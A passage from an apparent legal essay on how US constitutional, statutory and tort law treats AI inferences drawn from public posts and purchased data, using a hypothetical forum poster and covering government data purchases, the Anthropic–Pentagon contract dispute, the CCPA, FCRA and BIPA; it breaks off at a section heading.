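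Federal courts have generally rejected challenges to automated licence plate readers, which photograph passing cars and store the results, according to the Congressional Research Service. They have often reasoned that drivers display their plates in plain view. One company says police can now search its images with phrases such as "white F-150 with a ladder in the back". A federal judge has suggested that linking such images to a larger network, or enhancing them with AI, could at some point violate *Carpenter*, and asked, "But when?" An appeals court that allowed footage from a camera on a pole also warned that police might combine such cameras with facial recognition or AI to build "a far more comprehensive portrait of an individual's life".

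These judges at least accept that analysis might change the constitutional status of images that were not protected when the camera took them. But they made the remarks in cases the government won, and did not say how much analysis would be too much. They may also have been thinking mainly of better tracking, such as an AI system that replaces forty officers by finding the same truck at forty junctions. They did not clearly address a system that goes further and infers the driver's religion from those junctions.

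### Kerr on what a human sees

Courts disagree about how many people the police have searched when they have a computer search a large database. *Hey You, Get Out of My Cloud Data!*, a law review article on this kind of warrant, reports that Google scanned the records of 592 million people to find the 19 phones near the credit union. That was one of the largest searches in history if everyone in the database counts as searched, but a small one if only the people in the results do.

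Kerr (2026), in *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*, argues that courts should look mainly at the filter, meaning what the police asked the computer to find. In Kerr's view, the scale of a search depends on what the filter exposes to human observation, expressly or by implication. Kerr extends this approach to questions put to AI systems.

Suppose an officer gives a model the private messages of 10,000 forum users and asks which of them are pregnant. The model lists 40. The officer has learned something about those 40 and, by implication, something about the other 9,960. If the officer had asked who complained about a tram, the model would have read the same messages but revealed much less. This approach can therefore take account of inferences. It also meets Kerr's own demand for rules that police can apply in advance, because the officer knows the question before running the model.

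However, this approach does not protect Ruth's public posts. It measures the scale of a search through data, and a court would first have to find that the Fourth Amendment protects something in that data. In his brief in *Chatrie*, Kerr describes the *Katz* test as a way of finding "the modern-day technological equivalent of physical entry". Reading a public forum is not much like entering a house, even if the reader can infer a great deal from the posts.

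A more serious objection to Kerr's approach is that machines can act on inferences that no human sees. A border system might infer that a traveller is pregnant and send her for extra questioning without telling the officer why. Kerr's approach also fits poorly with *Smith*, where the Court treated the phone company's equipment like a human operator. It seems unfair to count a machine as a reader when that makes people lose their privacy but not when the government is using the machine. Kerr might reply that the instruction to question the traveller is itself an output that implies something about her. That reply works when the officer can guess the reason, but an unexplained instruction may expose almost nothing and still cause harm.

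False results also pose a problem. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a law review essay on Kerr's recent book, recounts how a Louisiana detective used facial recognition to identify a man called Reid and told the judge only that he had "a credible source". Reid spent six days in a Georgia jail before the police realised they had the wrong man. A court could still call the scan a search, since Kagan's principle does not depend on the result, but it is harder to say how much information the scan exposed, because it revealed nothing true about Reid.

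### Tanner on inferences as effects

In *From Data to Decisions*, Tanner (2026) argues that the Fourth Amendment should protect inferences directly, as "effects". Under her proposal, the government would conduct a search when it acquired detailed behavioural data or a model's outputs, even if a private company produced them. TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, summarises her as arguing that data brokers and inferences are two huge loopholes in the Amendment's protection. The inference loophole is real. Under *Carpenter*, the police need a warrant for records that would show Ruth visiting a clinic, but they may not need one to obtain an inference, drawn from her posts, that she is pregnant.

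The word "effects" is the weak part of the proposal. Gorsuch called Location History an effect because Chatrie could edit it, delete it and keep others out. Ruth can't do any of these things to a prediction on somebody else's computer, and may not know that it exists. Alito wrote, in a part of his dissent that no other Justice joined, that Chatrie did not own "historical facts about his movements in a given hour". If Chatrie had written a private memoir, the police could still have asked his proofreader whether he was at the credit union. If people owned every inference about them, suspects would also own what detectives inferred about them. It is hard to see why Ruth should own the fact of her pregnancy if Chatrie did not own the fact that he was near the credit union.

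Part of Tanner's proposal does not depend on the ownership claim, because she also builds on *Carpenter*, *Jones* and *Riley v. California* (2014), in which the Court required a warrant to search the phone of someone under arrest. A court could leave property aside and hold that people reasonably expect the government not to obtain intimate predictions about them. This would work best when an agency gets a finished prediction from a company, because a judge would have a definite acquisition to examine. When an officer runs a model on posts from a public forum, the agency acquires the prediction only by making it, and the court would still have to decide whether that is a search or just reasoning.

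## May a government buy or collect exposed data and have a model analyse it?

Most American agencies that have considered the question think they may buy or collect exposed data and have a model analyse it. In their view, the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant when the government compels a company to hand over people's location records, but not when it buys such records from a willing seller or reads what anyone can read. Officials call data that is for sale "commercially available information". According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, the data they buy includes location and browsing histories, financial transactions and social media posts.

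Ruth's posts are public, so an agency would gain little by buying them, but it could buy other data that fills in what she left out. Suppose it bought location records for the phones in her city, with a number in place of each owner's name. A model could extract the dates of the late trams and the clinic visit from her posts, and an analyst could look for the one phone that was in the right places on those days. The same records would show where that phone was at night, which is probably where Ruth lives.

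### What agencies have bought

*Government Purchases of Private Data* (Tokson, 2024) describes how the US immigration agency ICE used phone location data it bought from a broker. ICE began buying access to the data in 2018 from Venntel, and the data came from weather, shopping and game apps. It showed phones crossing the Mexican border at a closed KFC restaurant in San Luis, Arizona, probably through a tunnel. ICE told the local police, who pulled over the restaurant's owner and found drugs. Officers then got a warrant to search the restaurant and found the tunnel they had suspected was there.

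Missouri's highway patrol used a similar service, Fog Reveal, after a snake breeder was found dead at his breeding facility. Officers searched for phones that had been at the facility and in his home, picked one, and followed its movements over the previous month. The phone belonged to the family's babysitter, who had nothing to do with the murder.

The Pentagon acknowledges that it buys commercial data but has not revealed how much. Just Security cites press reports suggesting that it buys a great deal. US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day, some of which include the contents of people's communications.

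In January 2022, a panel advising the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US spy agencies, reported on these purchases, and the government declassified the report the following year. In a passage that Tokson quotes, the panel found that commercially available information covers "nearly everyone" and is as sensitive as what agencies once had to get by wiretaps, cyber espionage or physical surveillance. The finding is awkward for agencies that buy without a warrant, since they would normally need one to tap an American's phone. Those methods also required an agency to pick a target first, whereas a purchase can cover millions of people who are not suspected of anything.

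### The agencies' own rules

The 2024 Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information calls for the intelligence agencies to give "sensitive" data extra protection, but it does not classify even location records as always sensitive. Each agency decides whether a dataset qualifies because it contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' personally identifiable information, or more than a minimal volume of activities that establish a "pattern of life" over an extended period. The agency also chooses which safeguards to apply, such as restricting access, requiring written justification, or deleting information about Americans.

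These tests depend on what a dataset contains, not on what a model could infer from it. An agency might therefore decide that a collection of pseudonymous forum posts is not sensitive because it contains few names and no record of anyone's movements, even though a model could identify some of the posters and infer their health or politics. Just Security notes that the framework does not address how models might weaken its safeguards.

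An analyst can also start with a trait instead of a person, for example by asking a model who in a dataset is likely to join a protest. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used some 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights and anti-war groups, among others, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. A handful of analysts with a model could probably do as much. If the trait were rare, many of their files would be wrong. Just Security points out that an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a correct flag more than for acting on a false one. A person the model wrongly flags could end up on a watchlist that is nearly impossible to challenge.

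### Is data for sale exposed to the public?

The case for letting agencies buy data starts with purchases that anyone could make. In *Maryland v. Macon* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a detective did not conduct a search when he bought magazines in an adult bookshop, because the shop offered them to any customer. If an advertiser can buy phone location data, it may seem odd to stop the police from buying it too.

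Tokson replies that the public cannot really buy this data. Companies that sell tracking services to the police typically sell to nobody else, charge from several thousand to hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and try hard to keep their services out of public view. Advertisers do buy location data, but in large anonymised blocks that are not meant for tracking individuals. On this view, the data stays private in practice, so the government needs a warrant to buy it.

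The paper also argues that the Fourth Amendment could still apply if a court decides that the data is publicly available. The Supreme Court has sometimes found a search when the police did something that private people could do but generally don't. In *Bond v. United States* (2000), for example, an officer squeezed a bus passenger's bag to feel what was inside. Passengers expect others to push their bags around, but not to explore them by hand. The government also cannot avoid the Amendment by paying someone else to do what it may not do itself, such as taking infrared photographs of the inside of a house.

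Better models could undermine the first of these arguments. Tokson notes that even determined experts sometimes find it prohibitively hard to link anonymised location data to individuals. If models make that easy, any marketing company that buys a block of data could trace the movements of named people, and it would be harder to call the data private. The comparison with *Bond* would be weakened less, because hardly anyone buys a stranger's location history, however easy it becomes. The point about paying someone else applies well to Fog Reveal, whose employee worked closely with the Missouri officers, but less well to a broker that had compiled its data for advertisers before any agency asked for it.

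Kerr argues in his recent book that the Fourth Amendment should not cover data purchases, at least for now, because they are not yet common enough to justify a stricter rule and few court cases involve them. In *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of the book, Tokson replies that there are few cases because agencies hide their purchases from judges, and that some vendors' contracts forbid mentioning the purchases in legal proceedings. The San Luis police, for instance, kept the phone tracking out of their records and at first attributed the traffic stop to an "equipment violation".

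This seems a good answer to Kerr's point about the number of cases. Kerr could still say judges should wait until they understand the market, but they won't learn much by waiting if the contracts keep the evidence out of court.

### What Chatrie leaves open

Agencies have given two reasons for buying location data without a warrant, and *Chatrie* weakens only one of them. IRS officials had concluded that *Carpenter* did not protect the location data people disclose to apps, because they disclose it voluntarily. A Treasury watchdog doubted this argument in 2021, and it is much harder to defend now that the Supreme Court has rejected a similar one in *Chatrie*, about people who switched on Google's Location History.

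The other reason is that a sale involves no compulsion. The police in *Chatrie* forced Google to hand over its records, and the Court did not decide whether the result would have been different if Google had sold them willingly. The government can compare a willing broker to the Federal Express employees in *Jacobsen*, who chose to show a federal agent what they had found.

Much of Justice Kagan's reasoning also applies to purchases. A month of the babysitter's movements reveals the same visits to doctors and friends whether the police buy the records or demand them. If the Fourth Amendment limits what the government can learn about people, payment should make no difference. But a purchase may fall outside the Amendment if its main purpose is to protect people from being forced to give things up, although nobody forced Chatrie himself to do anything when the police went to Google.

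Under Justice Gorsuch's property approach, the result could differ from app to app. He relied partly on Google's promise to keep others out of its users' data. A weather app may have made no such promise, and its terms may even allow it to sell the data. But Tokson found that the explanations people see when an app requests their data typically don't mention selling it, so a user might still argue that the app had no right to sell it.

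A warrant requirement for purchases would make it harder to find Ruth's phone, but it would not stop an agency from running a model on her public posts.

### Anthropic's refusal

The legality of such purchases became a practical question for AI companies in early 2026, when the Pentagon wanted contracts that let it use models for any lawful purpose. If an agency can lawfully buy Americans' data without a warrant, such a contract would generally let it have a model analyse the data too.

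Anthropic's Claude was already running on the military's classified systems, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes its chronology from a later court opinion. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to add "any lawful use" language to its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

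In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". As an example, he said that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life. He argued that such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. This is close to the mosaic theory, but applied by a company through a contract rather than by a court through the Constitution.

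The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, had argued the department's case a few days earlier in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’ on military AI use*. He said that the country has "a robust set of laws about surveillance" and that the department has always complied with them. He called it undemocratic for a company to add its own policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed", and said the department would not allow it.

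Amodei said that buying the data is legal, and Michael said that the Pentagon obeys the law. Those claims are compatible, but the two disagreed about whether a supplier may refuse to help with something legal. Michael has a point that voters cannot remove Anthropic's management. But sellers often decline business, and Congress has failed to regulate AI analysis of purchased data rather than approving it. Amodei also accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

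According to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks*, Anthropic wanted the contract to bar the Pentagon from collecting Americans' public information in bulk, including location, browsing and financial data from brokers. The Pentagon refused. A general promise not to conduct mass surveillance would not have settled this, because the phrase has no fixed legal meaning. An essay in Lawfare says the Pentagon may lawfully film everyone who walks up to its doors and match their faces against images of known terrorists, but that targeting Americans' communications in bulk without individual warrants would be "wildly illegal". Just Security explains that the government does not count its purchases of data as surveillance.

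### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the day after Anthropic refused. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes some of the terms, which allow the department to use the models for "all lawful purposes" but not for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information". Axios noted that this restriction did not mention public information. An OpenAI spokesperson said the military could use public information only for authorised national security missions, and not to target Americans without a lawful defence or intelligence purpose.

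On 2 March OpenAI announced a further clause barring intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The clause also records the Pentagon's understanding that this covers deliberate tracking or monitoring with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services. OpenAI thus obtained a written limit on purchased data of the kind that the Pentagon had just refused Anthropic.

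The limit's effect depends on words such as "intentionally" and "deliberate". Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* argues that this wording could greatly weaken the limit, because large datasets also include Americans whom nobody meant to monitor. Pseudonyms make this worse. If Ruth is American, an analyst who asks a model to identify who wrote some forum posts may not know her nationality until the model has named her. The department could then say that it had not deliberately monitored an American.

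OpenAI's staff made broader claims. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* quotes Boaz Barak, who works on safety at the company, as saying that the deal does not permit analysis of bulk data bought from brokers. Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, said that the Pentagon has "no legal authority to do this". That is hard to reconcile with the military's known data purchases.

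Outsiders can't check most of this, because OpenAI has published only extracts of the contract. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told The Intercept (2026) that only releasing the contract would clarify what it allows. OpenAI says it can check compliance with the limits itself, because it runs the models on its own cloud systems, applies its own safety filters and has security-cleared engineers involved. It could end the contract if the government broke the terms. Ruth could not enforce them because she is not a party to the contract, and she would probably never learn of a breach.

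A limit in one company's contract covers only that company's models. In May the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use".

### The lawsuits and the missing framework

In March Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the department ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days. Anthropic sued over both designations, and the courts have split. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic.

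On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation. That concern relates more to weapons and operations than to analysing Americans' data. The ruling was about what the Pentagon may exclude from its supply chain, and it did not settle whether the Pentagon may buy location records without a warrant or have a model analyse them.

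Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

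The White House has made it riskier for other companies to follow Anthropic. On 5 June Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security that replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum and the safeguards attached to it. The new memorandum directs agencies to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with the administration's policy, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). It also requires the use of AI to respect civil liberties and privacy law, but gives no details. The administration planned to supply them in a policy framework in September 2026 but does not appear to have published one.

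### Bills to stop the purchases

Congress could close the gap by banning the purchases. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop federal agencies, including the Pentagon, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House passed it in 2024 with support from both parties, but the Senate never took it up.

The Biden administration opposed the bill, arguing that foreign governments and private companies could still buy the same data, so a ban would weaken American agencies without giving Americans any more privacy. It was right that others could still buy the data, which is a good reason to regulate brokers as well. But it overlooked that a government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest Ruth or put her on a watchlist. The tunnel in San Luis provides a better objection to a ban. ICE was looking at phones near the border in general, and if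 it had needed a warrant to look, it might never have had enough evidence to get one. Supporters of a ban have to accept that agencies will miss some crimes of this kind.

The broader Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026 would also ban federal purchases of Americans' data, according to a summary from Rep. Zoe Lofgren's office. It combines the ban with a four-year renewal of Section 702, a law that lets the government collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants and also captures messages from Americans. Its sponsors hoped the reforms would pass because the administration needed the renewal. House Republican leaders preferred a renewal without the reforms. One text they produced in the spring would have extended Section 702 for five years without meaningfully changing the rules on buying data, according to POGO's *Closing the Data Broker Loophole*. Trump, arguing for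 renewal, said he was willing to risk his own rights as a citizen for the military and the country.

Neither bill's ban on purchases would do much to protect public posts. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act covers data that would otherwise require a warrant, and an agency needs no warrant to read a forum. The Act might not even cover a company's prediction that Ruth is pregnant, if the company inferred it from posts that anyone could read.

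Congress extended Section 702 twice in April, then let it lapse on 12 June for the first time since passing it in 2008. The lapse put less pressure on Congress than the reform bill's sponsors might have hoped, because surveillance that a special court has already authorised can continue until March 2027, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026) explains. The bill is in the Senate Judiciary Committee, and ModernAction's tracking page, *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, lists no scheduled vote.

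## What claims do people in the United States have against companies?

A ban on government purchases would still let companies build profiles of people and sell those profiles to one another. Suppose Ruth lives in California, and a firm that screens employees scrapes a forum she uses, runs a model on her posts, works out who wrote them and tells her employer that she is probably pregnant. The model read only what she had published. Any claim she has against the firm must come from statutes or from the privacy torts, which judges developed case by case. Publishing the posts badly weakens her tort claims. Publication matters less under some statutes, because they regulate what a company makes from public material or what a buyer does with it.

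### Intrusion upon seclusion

Many American courts take the elements of these torts from the Restatement, a summary of judge-made law. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts, § 652* (1977), a person commits intrusion upon seclusion by intentionally intruding, physically or otherwise, on someone's solitude or private affairs in a way that would be highly offensive to a reasonable person. Examples include opening private mail, searching a wallet and looking into upstairs windows with binoculars. The intruder is liable even if they tell no one what they learned, so Ruth could in theory sue over the deduction itself.

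Her difficulty is that reading a public forum isn't much like opening someone's mail. New York's highest court considered a similar problem in *Nader v. General Motors* (1970), where the carmaker had allegedly used investigators against Ralph Nader, who criticised the safety of its cars. Interviewing his acquaintances was not an intrusion, because he had already told them whatever they knew. But the court thought an agent might have gone too far by getting close enough to Nader in a bank to see the denominations of the notes he was withdrawing, because being in a public place did not make everything about him public. Ruth could compare the model to that agent, but the agent saw something Nader had not shown to anyone in the room, and the model used only what she had posted.

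The closest precedent on inference favours companies. In *Dwyer v. American Express* (1995), the company had analysed cardholders' spending, sorted them into groups and rented out lists of the people in each group. An Illinois appeals court found no intrusion, because cardholders had voluntarily given the company information that would reveal their habits if analysed. The court thus treated the analysis as part of what they had disclosed. The case concerned shopping preferences, however, and the court might have hesitated if American Express had been renting out a list of pregnant women.

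Courts have been more receptive to claims that companies built profiles from data that was never public. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit let Facebook users sue for intrusion over allegations that the company had tracked their browsing on other websites after they logged out. In a case about smart televisions, a federal judge in California accepted that collecting people's viewing histories and profiling them could be a real injury, according to Mealey's *Smart TV Viewer Data Class Action Narrowed, But Privacy Claims Proceed* (2026). Claims over private data can still fail. In *Yunker v. Pandora Media*, a court dismissed privacy claims against a music service because its use or disclosure of a user's personal information was not highly offensive, according to the National Academies Press.

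### Telling one employer

Ruth might have a better claim over what the firm told her employer. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 652D* (1977), a person is liable for giving publicity to a matter concerning someone's private life if the publicity would be highly offensive to a reasonable person and the matter is "not of legitimate concern to the public". Her pregnancy easily meets the last condition. It is harder to say whether it is private, because nobody is liable for repeating what a person "leaves open to the public eye".

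The leading example of that rule concerns a man who helped stop an assassination attempt on President Ford and then sued newspapers for reporting that he was gay. He lost because hundreds of people in several cities already knew, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Publication of Private Facts*. Ruth's readers knew about a syrup and a long wait, but unless some of them had inferred her pregnancy, it was not already known. The Restatement treats facts as private if a person keeps them to herself or tells only family and close friends. I would be surprised if a court called a fact public just because an expert could have worked it out, though few courts have had to decide.

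The firm's better defence is that it told only one customer. The American Law Institute's Restatement defines publicity as telling the public at large, or so many people that the matter is sure to become public knowledge. Under this rule, a creditor invades a man's privacy by posting his unpaid debt in a shop window, but not by writing to his employer about it. Ruth's firm is like the creditor who wrote the letter, so she would probably lose even if she had never posted anything. A chatbot that named her to anyone who asked would be a harder case, since each answer goes to one person but the whole public can ask. The Restatement left room for courts to extend the tort to disclosures that fall short of publicity.

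If the model's inference was wrong, Ruth may have an even weaker case. This tort covers only true statements. False light, a related tort, also requires publicity, and defamation requires a statement that harms her reputation, which a mistaken report of pregnancy might not do.

### Exemptions for public information

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018 lets people find out what personal information a business holds about them, have some of it deleted and stop its sale. It applies to businesses that are fairly large or make much of their money from selling personal data. But its definition of personal information excludes "publicly available information".

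That exemption originally covered only government records. Since 2023, under changes to the Act that voters approved, it has also covered information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public, and information from widely distributed media. It even covers what a person tells a friend and the friend passes on, unless the person restricted it to a specific audience. This resembles the reasoning about misplaced trust in *Hoffa*, except that a privacy setting can preserve protection. The exemption does not cover biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge.

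Virginia and Colorado have similar exemptions. Ruth's forum posts fall within all of them, so the firm would not have to show her its copies, delete them or stop selling them. If she had posted in a group open only to approved members, she would have a good argument that the exemptions did not apply.

### California's opinion on inferences

The exemption covers the posts, but not necessarily what a company infers from them. *Opinion No. 20-303* (Bonta and Lee, 2022), a formal opinion from California's attorney general, considers whether people's right to know what a business has collected about them includes the business's own inferences. The opinion derives two conditions from the CCPA's definition of personal information, which expressly mentions inferences. The business must have drawn the inference from a kind of information listed in the definition, such as online activity, purchases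 or location. It must also have used the inference to create a profile of the person, that is, to predict something significant about them.

The second condition excludes trivial deductions. A business must disclose an inference about someone's "propensities", but not a customer's nine-digit postcode that it works out to deliver a parcel and then deletes.

Bonta and Lee conclude that a business must disclose its inferences about a person on request, whether it got the underlying facts from the person, a broker or a public source. This includes inferences drawn from public records, even though the business need not disclose the records themselves. They also reject the argument that inferences are exempt because a business generates them rather than collecting them, since the right covers information collected *about* a person, not just *from* them. A footnote mentions the pain that wrong or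 outdated inferences can cause, for example about pregnancy.

Ruth's case appears to meet both conditions. The firm drew its prediction from her online activity and put that prediction in a profile, so she could demand to see it even though her posts are exempt. The opinion required businesses to disclose inferences from exempt records, and the same reasoning should apply to exempt posts. The firm might object that the exemption covered only government records when the opinion was written, but according to the opinion, the voters' changes made no difference.

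The opinion does not bind judges, though, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Attorney General Issues Opinion Interpreting "Inferences" Under CCPA* (2022) notes that its legal weight will remain unknown until somebody litigates the question. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the opinion leaves open whether inferences from de-identified data count. Ruth's firm might argue that they don't, since her posts carried no name, but that would be hard to maintain after the firm had attached a name to them.

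A business can also withhold an inference if it proves that the inference is a trade secret. The opinion distinguishes a company's algorithm, which may well be secret, from the algorithm's conclusion about one person. Nobody had given the attorney general a concrete example of an inference that was itself a trade secret.

Even if Ruth can see the prediction, she may not be able to have it deleted, because the CCPA's right to delete covers information that a business collected *from* the person. The National Law Review says that businesses arguably need not delete inferences they generated themselves. She could ask the firm to correct a wrong prediction, and if the prediction is personal information, she should be able to opt out of its sale. California's Delete Act of 2023 goes further, requiring data brokers to start processing requests from a state website in August 2026 and to delete personal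 information *related to* the people who make them. This could help Ruth if the firm counts as a data broker and she asks before it sells the report.

She can't sue to enforce most of these rights. The CCPA lets individuals sue over some data breaches, but leaves other violations to the attorney general and the state's privacy agency. In February 2025, the agency used the idea behind the opinion against Background Alert, which sold profiles based on public records and inferred who might be connected to whom. The company had not registered as a data broker. It agreed to shut down until 2028 or pay a $50,000 fine.

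### Personal information inside a model

In 2024 the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* extended the CCPA's definition of personal information to AI systems. Francis, Do and Gray report in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that, under the amendment, personal information can exist in "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". They say this wording creates ambiguities for language models.

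If a model memorised Ruth's phone number from a leaked file and can output it, it makes some sense to say that the model contains the number. But a model that has never seen her posts can also output "pregnant" once somebody pastes them in. If that counted as containing personal information, every capable model would contain personal information about nearly everyone, and no developer could answer a request to see or delete it. The amendment makes more sense if it covers what a model retains from training. The rules on inferences would then cover the firm's use of the model on Ruth's posts. The amendment also keeps the exemption for public information, so a developer could still argue that posts the model memorised from a public forum are exempt.

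### Reports used against people

Ruth may have her best claim under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal statute from 1970. It covers companies that supply reports on people's character, reputation, personal characteristics or way of life for decisions about credit, insurance or jobs. It has no general exemption for information from public sources. An employer must get the person's written permission before obtaining such a report, and the company that compiles it must take reasonable steps to make it accurate. People can sue companies that break these rules.

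In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), a man sued a website that had compiled a profile of him from many sources. He alleged that it wrongly described him as a wealthy married father with a graduate degree. The Supreme Court asked whether the errors had caused him concrete harm, and a lower court later held that they had. The Supreme Court did not dismiss the claim on the ground that the sources were open to others.

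That requirement would matter a lot if Ruth's firm had not shared its guess. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had compared people's names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers and flagged 8,185 people in the lawsuit as possible matches. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of them sue for damages over the inaccurate flags because their reports had gone to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because their flags had stayed in the company's files. A person may therefore have no claim in federal court over a false inference that a company never shares.

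The Act would not cover a firm that sold the prediction only to pram advertisers. If Ruth's employer fired her because of the report, the law against pregnancy discrimination would apply regardless of how the employer learned of the pregnancy.

### Faces in public photographs

The clearest example of protection for something derived from public data comes from Illinois. Clearview AI copies photographs from public websites, including social media, and uses AI to turn each face into a set of numbers describing its geometry. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets other pictures of that person and links to the pages they came from. The pictures and pages can reveal the person's name, relationships, politics and religion, much as a model can attach a name to Ruth's posts.

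Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires private companies to give written notice and get a written release before they collect scans of face geometry, fingerprints or voiceprints. A person can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The Act doesn't restrict looking at photographs, but people could still bring a claim over a scan of face geometry made from a public photograph.

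In 2022, Clearview settled a case brought by the ACLU. It accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with BIPA, and agreed to let Illinois residents opt out. According to Fortune (2024), it could still work with federal agencies and with local police outside Illinois.

Clearview could not afford a large payment, so it settled a separate group of class actions on unusual terms. If the company was sold or listed on a stock exchange, the class would have received the value of a 23% stake, estimated at $51.75 million in January 2024. A court-appointed official could instead have sold the class's claim or demanded 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval. Clearview accepted no new limits on its business, and class members would have profited from its growth.

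On 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, threw out the settlement because of how the plaintiffs had divided the money. Each member from Illinois would have received ten shares, each member from California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one, but nobody had separately represented the people who would get one share. Hamilton (2026), writing for the court in *In re Clearview AI*, found nothing inherently wrong with payment in equity or the lack of an injunction.

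Those shares roughly show how much people lose through exposure when they have no biometric statute to rely on. Hamilton called the nationwide claim that Clearview had unjustly enriched itself "speculative". The plaintiffs, Hamilton pointed out, accused the company only of scraping and analysing pictures already posted in public, not of hacking or deception. The court agreed that the California, New York and Virginia claims were "novel and untested", because none of the laws behind them specifically covered biometric data.

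Plaintiffs are now trying to apply BIPA to AI training. *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors* (Meisel, 2026) reports that journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed nine class actions in May 2026 against companies including Google, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia. The plaintiffs say the companies extracted voiceprints from their recordings to train voice models. Nvidia used publicly available recordings, according to *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). The outcomes may depend on whether the voiceprints can identify anyone. *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that by August Google and Meta had asked judges to dismiss the suits against them.

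BIPA would not help Ruth even if she moved to Chicago. A model that recognises her writing does something similar to Clearview's software, but the Act does not list writing style as a biometric identifier and expressly excludes "writing samples". The Act also excludes photographs, but it separately protects the face geometry a company extracts from them. It has no equivalent provision for the patterns a model extracts from prose.

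### Who can object to scraping

The best-known American case about scraping also involved predictions. hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions of which employees were likely to be recruited away. LinkedIn told hiQ to stop in 2017, relying partly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary order that let hiQ continue, reasoning that visiting a page anyone can see without a password probably isn't access "without authorization" under the Act.

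LinkedIn had argued that its members' privacy was at stake. More than 50 million of them had used a setting that stopped the site from announcing changes to their profiles, perhaps because they didn't want their bosses to guess that they were job hunting. The court thought they might have wanted to avoid bothering their contacts, and doubted that people who made their profiles public expected privacy in them. It did not separately consider whether members expected privacy in hiQ's forecasts. No member was a party to the case, so nobody had much reason to argue that question.

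hiQ eventually lost on other grounds. A judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and in December 2022 it accepted a $500,000 judgment and a ban on further scraping. Contract claims don't always work for platforms, however. Proskauer (2024), a law firm that represented the scraping company Bright Data, reports that California courts ruled for its client in two disputes that year, one of them brought by X, formerly Twitter. Reddit has had more success so far. In July 2026 a judge let most of its case against SerpApi proceed, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. Reddit accuses SerpApi of scraping its content and selling it to the AI company Perplexity.

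A platform that wins such a case may incidentally protect its users, but it is defending its own control over their posts and can still license those posts to an AI developer.

### Suits over training data

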